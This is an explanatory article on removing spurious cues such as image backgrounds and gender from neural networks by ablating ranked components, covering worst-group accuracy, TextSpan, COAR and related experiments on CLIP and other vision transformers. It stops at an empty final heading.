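# Removing spurious features from neural networks by ablating ranked components, and what else breaks

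## Spurious features, model components and the argument for removal

Neural networks often learn cues that merely accompany the right answer in their training examples. Component ablation is one way to remove such a cue after training. A researcher ranks the network's parts by how strongly each one carries the cue, switches off the highest-ranked parts, and leaves the rest unchanged. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a network compute, and researchers have tried it on both image classifiers and language models. Its success depends on how the network stores the cue and what else the switched-off parts were doing.

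### Two examples of a spurious feature

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. In a well-known example, a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, so the network can score well by using the colour of the ground, but it will then label a cow on sand as a camel.

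In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. One of these reasons can apply without the others, and the correlations in the two datasets used as running examples here are spurious for rather different reasons.

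Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to control the cue exactly. They cut birds out of photographs from a standard collection and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

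Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives their sizes: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) counts the dataset among four widely used benchmarks.

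The other example is a text dataset, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. The researchers searched a web crawl for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They took the occupation from that first sentence, then deleted it. The classifier has to predict an occupation such as "nurse" from the remaining text, which might include a degree, a hospital speciality and a few pronouns. The researchers also used the pronouns to assign the gender label.

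Gender is a protected attribute, which is one kind of spurious feature. It occurs naturally in these biographies and predicts occupation in them, as it probably would in new data, so the objection to using it rests on relevance and harm. Gender is also much more diffuse than an image background. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", classifiers still predicted the subject's gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time on a sample balanced so that chance was 50%. Words like "husband" and "mother" carried some of the remaining signal.

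Networks use such cues partly because they learn simple patterns sooner. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small two-layer network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The correct label depended on a combination of two inputs, while a third input agreed with the label most of the time. The network learned the third input first, exponentially fast, and its growing reliance on that input then suppressed learning of the combination. When the third input correlates nearly perfectly with the label and the number of inputs is large, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the two agree and to zero where they disagree.

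### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, because the groups in which the cue misleads are small. The usual measure is therefore worst-group accuracy. One sorts the test examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, computes the accuracy within each group, and reports the lowest. For a classifier f, an input x with true label y, and groups g:

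worst-group accuracy = min over g of P( f(x) = y | x belongs to g )

The gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy. Some invented figures show how large it can be:

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 600 | 582 | 97% |
| Landbird on water | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| All images | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

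The classifier's average accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy on waterbirds over land is 50%, no better than chance, so the gap is 40 points. The average also depends on the mix of images. The same classifier would average about 80% if every group had the same number of images. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water in their test set to measure the rare groups reliably, then weight the average by the proportions in the training data.

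Their real results resemble the invented ones. After standard training, a ResNet-50, a common image network, reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. For biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the shares of men and women in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly. One simple classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. In both cases, the gap can shrink because the best-served group gets worse, so a smaller gap doesn't prove improvement.

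### Components and their contributions

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or square patches of an image) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). That vector starts a running sum called the residual stream. Every layer reads the current sum, computes something from it, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

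Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each of which moves information between tokens and adds its own output to the stream. An MLP layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to get the activations of the layer's neurons, and multiplies these by a second matrix. Each neuron therefore adds its activation times a fixed output vector to the stream.

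A component here is any part of a network that one can switch off separately: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or, in the older convolutional image networks, a filter that responds to a small pattern wherever it occurs in the image.

Because the stream is a sum, the final representation, the vector from which the network computes its answer, is a sum as well:

r = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here c₀ comes from the input vector, and each other term is the direct contribution of one component, which is the vector that the component itself adds to the final representation. This excludes any influence the component has through later ones. However, transformers rescale the stream before using it, by a factor that depends on the whole sum. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds this factor at its value from the unaltered run, so that each component's effect on the output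 stays linear.

The decomposition is especially convenient in CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors in the same space. Training pushes an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "An image of a" followed by the class name, encodes the texts, and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples or further training.

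If w and l are the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", scaled to length one, CLIP classifies an image as "waterbird" when r · (w − l) is positive. Because r is the sum of the component vectors c, each component contributes c · (w − l) to this total. We can then check whether a component's contribution varies with the bird or with the background.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the sum to find which layers have the largest direct effect. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP layers with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell by only one to three percentage points. Nearly all the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

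The MLP layers can still affect the output indirectly. In a later paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied how neurons affect the output through later attention heads. They found that neurons with almost no direct contribution had a substantial effect through these heads.

### Kinds of ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with an uninformative value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the common choices. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with the component's output on another input drawn at random.

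Each of these replacement values can do harm of its own. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component supplied, from spoofing, the harm done by the replacement itself. Spoofing may make the rest of the network treat the input as a different one, or put the network in a state that never arose in training. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm on a task in which the small language model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the loss caused by zero ablation, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation and 17.7% of that caused by resampling. A good part of the damage seen after an ablation may therefore come from the replacement value.

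Replacing outputs with zeros did worst. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that all components share one stream, so a missing term can push the inputs of later components outside their normal range. A mean is closer to what those components usually receive, but it can be biased. About 74% of the Waterbirds training images have a land background, so the mean output of a background-sensitive head over the training set leans towards land, and replacing the head's output with that mean gives every image the same lean.

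The other choice is when to make the replacement. In direct-contribution ablation, the researcher runs the network normally and then replaces the component's term in the final sum. In forward-pass ablation, the researcher replaces the component's output while the network is running, so later components receive an altered stream and can react to it.

A direct-contribution ablation, which removes a component's term from the final sum, can look better or worse than zeroing the same component during the forward pass. Suppose that on a water background head A adds 3 units in favour of "waterbird", and a later head B tops the total up to 4. Removing A's term from the final sum leaves 1 unit, but zeroing A during the forward pass leaves 4, because B then supplies all of it. If B instead adds twice whatever A wrote, the intact total is 9. Removing A's term then leaves 6 units, and zeroing A during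 the forward pass leaves none. Compensation like B's in the first case is called self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter language model.

### The argument for removal

The established remedies for a spurious feature involve more training, and some of them work well. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With strong regularisation (a penalty that stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly), it reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy, a fair benchmark for any ablation. But Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, call the availability of such labels a strong assumption. Retraining only the last layer takes less computation, but *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*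 (2026) notes that such methods fail when the data contain no minority-group examples.

Ablation could avoid most of this. It takes no training steps, and scoring the components may require few labels. The edit is a short list of switched-off parts, which others can inspect, test and reverse. Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in this way. However, anyone who uses worst-group accuracy to decide how many components to switch off still needs group labels for at least a validation set. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts retraining methods with that requirement in a separate category, between those that need group labels throughout training and those that need none. An ablation tuned in this way belongs in the same category.

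The case for ablation rests on five premises. Depending on which one fails, ablation leaves the cue in place, removes useful abilities along with it, or removes it only temporarily.

1. The feature acts through few components. It would count against this if worst-group accuracy crept up slowly as one ablated more and more parts, with no small set making most of the difference. The evidence so far is mixed. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, scored neurons by how far they depend on pixels of the bird or of the background. Fitting a new linear classifier to the 100 most bird-dependent of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. The same kind of selection made results worse for DINOv2, a newer image model, most likely because its individual neurons mix bird and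 background.

2. The ranking finds those components. The plainest test is a layer-matched random control, in which one ablates randomly chosen components from the same layers, over several draws. If they do as well as the selected ones, the ranking has added nothing. Rankings that disagree with each other are another bad sign. Li and Janson took as their reference an ablation that swaps in the component's output on a matched sentence with different names. Importance scores from mean ablation had a rank correlation of 0.825 with that reference, and scores from zero ablation only 0.590.

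3. The selected components do little else that matters. The evidence against this would be collateral loss, meaning any fall in wanted behaviour caused by an ablation aimed at something else. Waterbirds alone is badly suited to revealing it, since a network that had lost all ability to recognise scenery could still get a perfect score. The 2024 study of CLIP's neurons gives some reason for concern, because it found single neurons that correspond to unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

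4. The rest of the network does not restore the feature. Other components may already carry the same information, which is redundancy, or later ones may change their output in response to the ablation. Direct-contribution ablation excludes the response by construction but does nothing about redundancy. A telling test is to swap the background behind the same bird after the ablation and see whether the answer still changes. It is less telling if another classifier can still detect the background in the final representation, because a network may carry information that has no effect on its answer.

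5. Later training does not bring the feature back. This matters whenever someone fine-tunes the edited model, that is, trains it further on new data. A return of worst-group accuracy to its old level after fine-tuning would count against the premise, particularly if the answers again changed with the background. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof suggests that this could happen quickly wherever the new data contain the same correlation, although it concerns a small network trained from scratch, and an edited network starts from weights that already encode much of the task.

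## Ranking components by the feature they represent

Researchers can find the components that carry a cue by working out what each component represents. On Waterbirds, a head whose output changes with the scenery and hardly at all with the bird would be a good candidate for ablation. Choosing heads this way requires no group labels, because the researcher never checks which images the network gets wrong. The researcher does need to know what the cue is and have some way to describe in words what a head's output represents. CLIP makes this fairly easy because its image and text vectors share a space.

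### The contribution of a single head

Gandelsman and colleagues split each attention layer's term in the sum into the contributions of its heads. Alongside the image patches, CLIP's image encoder processes one extra token, the class token, and computes the image's final vector from it. A head adds to the class token by taking a weighted sum over all the tokens and passing it through a matrix of its own. For an image with N patches, its direct contribution is

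c = P W (α₀z₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α_N z_N)

Here zᵢ is the vector of token i as it enters the layer, αᵢ is the attention weight the head gives that token (the weights add up to 1), W is the head's matrix, and P projects the result into the space that images and texts share. P also includes the final rescaling of the stream.

After the projection, a head's contribution lies in the same space as the text vectors, so its inner product with the vector for "a beach" measures how far that head pushes the image towards that description. Gandelsman and colleagues worked with three sizes of CLIP, ViT-B (base), ViT-L (large) and ViT-H (huge). In ViT-L, the last four layers supply nearly all of the direct effect. Each layer has 16 heads, so there are 64 heads to name.

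### TextSpan

A head's output usually varies in several ways at once, so one text is rarely enough to describe it. TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues devised, looks for a short list of texts that together account for as much of this variation as possible. It resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, except that every direction has to be the vector of some text in a fixed pool. No formula gives the best list, so TextSpan builds one greedily:

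1. Run many images through CLIP and collect the head's contribution to each.
2. Encode every text in the pool, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
3. For each text, take the inner product with the head's contribution to every image, and compute the variance of these numbers across the images.
4. Add the text with the highest variance to the list.
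5. Subtract the chosen direction from all the contributions and all the text vectors.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the list is long enough.

Step 5 keeps near-synonyms off the list. Suppose the variance is 9 for "desert", 8 for "sand dunes" and 3 for "city street". TextSpan picks "desert" first. Subtracting that direction also removes most of the variance for "sand dunes", because the two vectors are nearly parallel. TextSpan therefore picks "city street" next.

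The pool held 3,498 short image descriptions. The researchers generated them with GPT-3.5, then asked it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. To test whether the lists captured enough, they replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto 60 chosen texts and everything else with its average. ViT-L still classified 72.77% of ImageNet images correctly, down from 75.25%. Pools of common English words or random vectors did worse at every list length. This is good evidence that 60 texts per head retain most of what matters for recognising objects, but a person naming a head relies on the first few texts, which may capture much less.

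Some of the lists have an obvious theme. The table shows three of the top five descriptions for four heads in ViT-L, with layers numbered from zero.

| Head | Theme | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geolocation | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert"; "Picture taken in Cyprus"; "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color"; "Sepia-toned photograph"; "Image with a red color" |
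| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects"; "An image of the number 3"; "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 22, head 4 | None obvious | "An image with dogs"; "Serene waterfront scene"; "A picture of a baby" |

The last head is an awkward case for removing backgrounds because it responds to both waterfronts and animals. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a head may lack a clear theme because it has no coherent role, because the pool of descriptions lacks the right one, or because it has a clear role only in combination with other heads.

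TextSpan orders the descriptions within each head, but not the heads themselves. A person reads each head's list and decides whether the head is about location, so the heads are only sorted into two groups.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads by hand, then ablated the direct contributions of every head they had marked as "geolocation" or "image location". As a control they ablated ten random heads, did this five times, and reported the best of the five results. These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

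| Model | Unedited | Best of five random ablations | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The result for ViT-L is impressive for an edit without any training, although it is well short of the 84.6% that Group DRO reached with a different network. Before the edit, ViT-L correctly classified 94.8% of landbirds over land and 47.7% over water, a difference of 47 points. Afterwards the figures were 94.9% and 72.9%, a difference of 22. For waterbirds, the difference between backgrounds shrank from 27 points to 14. The ablation therefore removed roughly half of the model's dependence on the background, while accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by one point. In ViT-H, accuracy on that group fell further, from 69.8% to 62.3%.

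Random ablation also helped, by 10.0 points in ViT-L and 6.7 in ViT-B. Ablating heads chosen by their labels gained 15.2 points more than random ablation in ViT-L, 5.2 more in ViT-B and 6.3 more in ViT-H. I can see three explanations for the random gains, with different implications for the method.

The control result is the best of five random draws. The average draw did no better and may well have done worse, so the comparison is strict on the labelled heads. But the maximum alone doesn't show how much the draws varied, and the researchers describe the control only as ten random heads, which may differ from the location heads in layer and number.

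The random draws may also have included location heads. If ten of the 64 late heads respond to location, ten heads drawn at random from the 64 will include at least one of them about 84% of the time. Part of the gain from ablating random heads would then come from removing the cue, and comparing against this control would understate the value of the labels.

An ablation can raise worst-group accuracy without making the model less dependent on the background if it moves every image's score towards "landbird". This shift would help landbirds over water, which were the worst group in both ViT-B and ViT-L, and harm waterbirds. It can't explain the whole effect of ablating the location heads, because it can't help both landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Both groups improved in all three models, by 25.2 and 11.6 points respectively in ViT-L. The same breakdown for the random ablations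 would show whether they removed any of the background cue.

A later replication was less favourable. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) used TextSpan as a baseline for their own method, Locate-Then-Correct, and raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy from 44.5% to 61.8%. On CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of animals in unusual habitats, TextSpan lowered accuracy at all three model sizes. Yeo, Mao and colleagues also object that TextSpan's labels depend on interpretation, so two people may choose different heads.

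### A worked example

Gandelsman and colleagues describe the edit as mean ablation in their main text and as zeroing in an appendix. This difference matters because the replacement value can determine whether an image is classified correctly.

The margin r · (w − l) is positive when CLIP predicts "waterbird". For one image of a waterbird on land, an attention head that represents the bird adds 1.2 to the margin, a head that represents the location adds −1.5, and all other components together add 0.1.

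| Term | Unedited | Location head set to 0 | Location head set to −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird head | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Location head | −1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Margin | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Answer | Landbird | Waterbird | Waterbird |

The unedited model's answer is wrong. Suppose the location head always adds −1.5 on land and 1.5 on water. Over a set of images split equally between land and water, its mean is 0, and the margin after mean ablation is 1.3. If three quarters of the images show land, the mean is ¾ × (−1.5) + ¼ × 1.5 = −0.75, and the margin is 0.55.

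That is still enough for this bird, but not for a less distinctive one. If the bird head adds 0.5 instead of 1.2, a replacement value of 0 gives a margin of 0.6 and the right answer, while −0.75 gives −0.15 and the wrong one. Before the edit, the less distinctive bird had a margin of 2.1 on water, so mean ablation over the unbalanced set would turn a correct answer into an error, even though the location head no longer responds to the background. Taking the mean over a balanced set avoids the problem but requires background labels.

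The example also holds the bird head's 1.2 fixed, but part of it may come from scenery information that earlier components wrote into the stream. Ablating only direct contributions leaves that part in place.

### Models without a text encoder

Most image models have no text encoder, so nobody can compare their components directly with descriptions. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) extended the approach to five such models: DeiT, Swin and MaxViT, which learned to classify ImageNet from its labels, and DINO and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The researchers also replaced the yes-or-no labels with a continuous score, because they found that one component often encodes several features and one feature is often spread over several components.

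They first had to write each model's representation as a sum of contributions from its components. This is laborious by hand for Swin and MaxViT, which restrict attention to parts of the image and merge patches between layers. Their algorithm, RepDecompose, works backwards through the record of operations that produced the representation. At each linear operation, such as an addition or a multiplication by a fixed matrix, it divides the result among the inputs, and it stops at non-linear operations. The researchers also cut the record at each component's input so that each term contains only a direct contribution. From the later layers alone, they obtained 65 components each for DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, 134 for Swin and 156 for MaxViT.

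The next step, CompAlign, translates these contributions into CLIP's space. It learns a separate linear map fᵢ for each component, so that the translated contributions add up to roughly the vector that CLIP gives the same image. Training minimises

E[ 1 − cos( Σᵢ fᵢ(cᵢ), z_CLIP ) ] + λ Σᵢ ‖ fᵢᵀfᵢ − I ‖

The first term is the average mismatch in direction between the translated sum and CLIP's vector. The second penalises maps that are not orthogonal, which do more than rotate or reflect. Without this penalty, a map could stretch a minor feature of a component until it looked like the main one. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that the maps preserve the order of vector lengths, within and between components, only if each is an orthogonal map multiplied by the same constant.

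Translation can change a component's description considerably. DeiT has its own vectors for the ImageNet classes, so the researchers could run TextSpan on its components without translating them and use the results as a reference. After translation, an average of 18.5% of a component's top ten descriptions matched the reference exactly, compared with 15.5% without the orthogonality penalty and 8% with one shared map. Ten random picks from 1,000 classes would match about 1% of the time, so the maps preserve some information.

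To score components for a feature, one lists some examples of it. For "location" the researchers chose "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They encoded these with CLIP and made the resulting directions b₁ to b_k perpendicular to one another. The score of component i is then

score(i) = average over j of corr( bⱼ · fᵢ(cᵢ), bⱼ · Σₘ fₘ(cₘ) )

where the correlation runs over the images. A component scores highly for location if its projections on these directions rise and fall with those of the whole representation.

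The score is a correlation, so it doesn't depend on the size of a component's contribution. A component whose projections are always a tenth of the whole representation's scores 1, and so does one whose projections are always half. A high score therefore shows that a component tracks location, but removing that component may make little difference. The researchers compared their component rankings with another ranking, based on how closely each component's similarity to a text follows CLIP's own, and found average rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.85. Both rankings use the same translated contributions, though, so errors in the translation could affect both.

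For Waterbirds, the researchers looked for components that score high for "location" and low for "bird", ranking them by the first score minus the second. A component that scores 0.8 for "location" and 0.7 for "bird" has a difference of 0.1, so it ranks below one with scores of 0.5 and 0.1. This rule protects components that also represent birds, but it may leave in place some of the components that represent the background most strongly.

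They first rebuilt Waterbirds without the background photographs that already contained birds. They then ablated the top ten components in each model by setting each to its mean over Waterbirds. The table gives accuracies in per cent; the average weights the four groups equally.

| Model | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 73.3 | 81.5 | 87.4 | 91.3 |
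| CLIP (ViT-B) | 50.7 | 74.4 | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| DINO | 80.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Swin | 83.4 | 87.1 | 92.7 | 94.4 |
| MaxViT | 77.7 | 81.4 | 87.5 | 88.7 |

Worst-group accuracy rose in all six models. CLIP gained 23.7 points, about twice the gain from ablating hand-labelled heads in a CLIP model of the same size, although the two experiments used different versions of the images. DINOv2 had little room to improve. Swin and MaxViT gained only 3.7 points each, which fits the researchers' observation that no single component in these two models responds strongly to any feature. The researchers' layer-by-layer ablations also suggest that models trained on ImageNet store useful features redundantly.

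After the edit, accuracy on images whose background matched the bird fell in five of the six models and stayed the same in Swin. In CLIP it fell from 92.0% to 81.4% for waterbirds on water, and from 94.8% to 85.7% for landbirds on land. Some loss is unavoidable, because the unedited model relies on the background to get some of these images right. The rest could have occurred because the edit damaged the model's ability to recognise birds. Testing the same birds on a plain background before and after the edit would help separate these two causes.

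The experiment's main weakness is that Balasubramanian and colleagues report no random ablation. Ablating ten random heads raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy by up to 10 points in the earlier study, so the ranking may contribute little to some of these gains.

### Automated labels and stricter controls

Later researchers have tried to replace TextSpan's human reader with language models. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, gave ChatGPT the top five descriptions of each late head and had it propose a label. Three language models then judged whether each description fitted the label, and a description counted only if all three agreed that it did. Across six CLIP models, all five descriptions fitted for only 17% to 33% of heads, so a one-word label doesn't fully describe most heads. One head labelled "locations" had Monument Valley, Andorra and Fiji among its descriptions,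 but also a prairie grouse. Ablating it on Waterbirds could remove information about birds as well as scenery.

The labels have some predictive value. When Madasu and colleagues switched off the consistent location heads in a ViT-B model, its accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. Switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. This supports the ranking, but it also reveals a loss that can't be measured on Waterbirds, because that task doesn't involve recognising places.

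They also found that ablating all the consistent heads generally did more damage than ablating the same number of other heads, drawn at random five times. In one ViT-B model, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 68.2% to 51.7%. Heads with a clear label are evidently among the model's most important, so ablating them is risky.

Automated labels still depend on the pool of texts. TextSpan cannot describe a head as responding to gender if no text in the pool mentions gender. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) therefore added 42 occupations and six demographic descriptions to the pool. The paper used the resulting lists only to corroborate a separate numerical ranking, which seems sensible.

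The best controls come from work on models that generate text. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) ranks heads using a method related to TextSpan. The method takes a list of words for a concept, looks up the vectors the language model uses to produce them, and computes the fraction of variance in a head's output that these vectors can explain. The layer-matched random controls are ten independently drawn sets of heads, none of which overlaps with the selected set.

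In one experiment on Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, attention heads were selected for country names, and the sign of their outputs was reversed during the forward pass instead of the heads being ablated. Changing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, clearly reduced performance on questions whose answer is a country, while performance on other questions declined more slowly. Changing randomly chosen heads had no significant effect. In LLaVA, a model that describes images, reversing the outputs of 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value.

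This is stronger evidence that a ranking can find the right heads than anything from Waterbirds. But the problem is somewhat different, because the targeted concept was part of the model's output, whereas a spurious feature influences an answer about something else. Reversing the sign of a head's output is also a more drastic edit than replacing it with an average. Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete word list can bias the selection of heads, much as a poor pool of texts can in TextSpan.

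All these rankings measure what a component represents, which may differ from what the network uses for the task. The output of a head that distinguishes Paris from Seoul varies strongly with location, but if that output is nearly perpendicular to w − l, ablating the head will hardly change whether CLIP answers "waterbird" or "landbird". *CIGMA*, by Maliha and Hougen, uses no text descriptions. It replaces an image's background with a plain colour and measures how much the prediction changes, then repeats the measurement with one head switched off. The heads whose removal most reduces this change rank first.

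## Ranking components by their effect on predictions

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) describes an attention head in an image transformer that responds to a cue in chest X-rays but may not influence the diagnosis. Hospitals often stamp text in the corner of an X-ray, and a classifier can learn to rely on the stamp instead of the lungs. The head favoured the corner over the centre in 123 of 200 X-rays. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

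They then zeroed this head in a classifier that diagnoses chest conditions. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images in which the head attended to the corner and for 5.2% of the others. Zeroing two more suspect heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%, so the edit still affected the first group no more than the second. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry the text. However, they tested how painting over the text affected the head's attention, not the diagnosis, so the diagnosis may never have depended on the text.

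Ranking components by their effect avoids this ambiguity, because a component ranks high only if switching it off changes the prediction, but it requires labelled examples on which the cue misleads the network. A component may also change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the cue, so the choice of examples matters a lot.

### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest way to measure a component's effect is to switch it off and leave everything else running. The measurement needs a number that reflects how well the network does on one image. A common choice is the correct-class margin, which is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong class. The network is right when the margin is positive. For an image z and a component i, the leave-one-out score is

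LOO(i) = margin(z, network intact) − margin(z, i ablated)

A component's score is positive if it supports the right answer and negative if it favours a wrong one. If the margin for a waterbird on land is −0.4 in the intact network and 0.3 without a certain filter, that filter scores −0.7, and removing it corrects the mistake. Because the ablation happens during the forward pass, the score includes the filter's influence through later layers.

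Scoring each component takes a separate run. This is manageable for the 144 heads of a ViT-B CLIP model, and *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) tested them all this way on an image retrieval task. But a ResNet-50 has 22,720 convolutional filters, so scoring them all takes that many runs for every image.

A gradient gives a cheaper estimate. It describes how fast the margin changes as each weight changes, and a single forward and backward pass yields it for every weight at once. If ablation means setting a component's weights to zero, then

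LOO(i) ≈ (gradient of the margin with respect to i's weights) · (i's weights)

This estimate assumes that the margin changes linearly as the filter's weights shrink from their current values to zero. It is good for small changes, but deleting a filter is a large one. For instance, if the margin rises with the square of a filter's strength, the estimate is twice the true effect. Interpretability researchers use similar versions of both scores, called activation patching and attribution patching, which replace activations instead of weights.

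Both scores describe the effect of removing one component, but an edit usually removes dozens or hundreds. The components' separate effects may not add up to the effect of removing them together, particularly when several carry the same information. Nam and colleagues also found, in *Causal Head Gating*, that a head's role in the Llama 3 language models depends on its interactions with other heads.

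### COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, addressed this by removing many components at once, over and over, and working out afterwards how much each had mattered. Their method is called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For one image and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random 5% of the filters, set their weights to zero, run the image through the network and record the margin.
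2. Repeat this 100,000 times with a new random subset each time.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of filters that were left on.
4. Read the regression weight of each filter as its attribution.

The fitted model for a set C′ of ablated components is

margin(z, C′ ablated) ≈ b + sum of wᵢ over all components i outside C′

where b is a constant and the fit minimises the squared error over all the runs. Each filter is missing from about 5,000 of the 100,000 runs. Its weight is roughly the average margin with the filter on minus the average margin with it off. If those averages are 2.1 and 1.8, the weight is about 0.3. The sign has the same meaning as in leave-one-out, but the rest of the network is now in a state closer to that of an edited network.

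To test the attributions, Shah and colleagues ablated new random subsets of components and compared the real margins with the predicted ones. With 5% of the ResNet-50's filters ablated, the correlation averaged 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best of the four alternatives. COAR therefore accounts for roughly 42% of the variation in the margin, and leave-one-out for roughly 12% (the squares of the correlations).

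The comparison favours COAR somewhat, because its training and test subsets came from the same distribution. But COAR still beat leave-one-out when the researchers cut its number of runs to a fifth. That left 20,000 runs per image, slightly fewer than leave-one-out needs, so extra computation doesn't explain COAR's lead. COAR also worked on language models. With 2.5% of the components ablated, the correlation was 0.85 for GPT-2 on short stories and 0.66 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on yes-or-no questions.

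A correlation of 0.65 leaves much unexplained. Part of the reason is the assumption that each component has the same effect regardless of which others are missing. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that this assumption leaves out the relationships between components, and *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that capturing joint effects requires extra terms. Shah and colleagues saw some sign of the problem in a smaller network, where the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when they ablated 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used for fitting.

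The test used random subsets of components, but someone editing the network ablates the components with the most extreme scores, and some of those scores will be extreme because of estimation error. Good predictions for random subsets therefore don't guarantee a good prediction for the chosen subset. That prediction has to be checked by ablating the subset and measuring the effect.

### The COAR-Edit statistic

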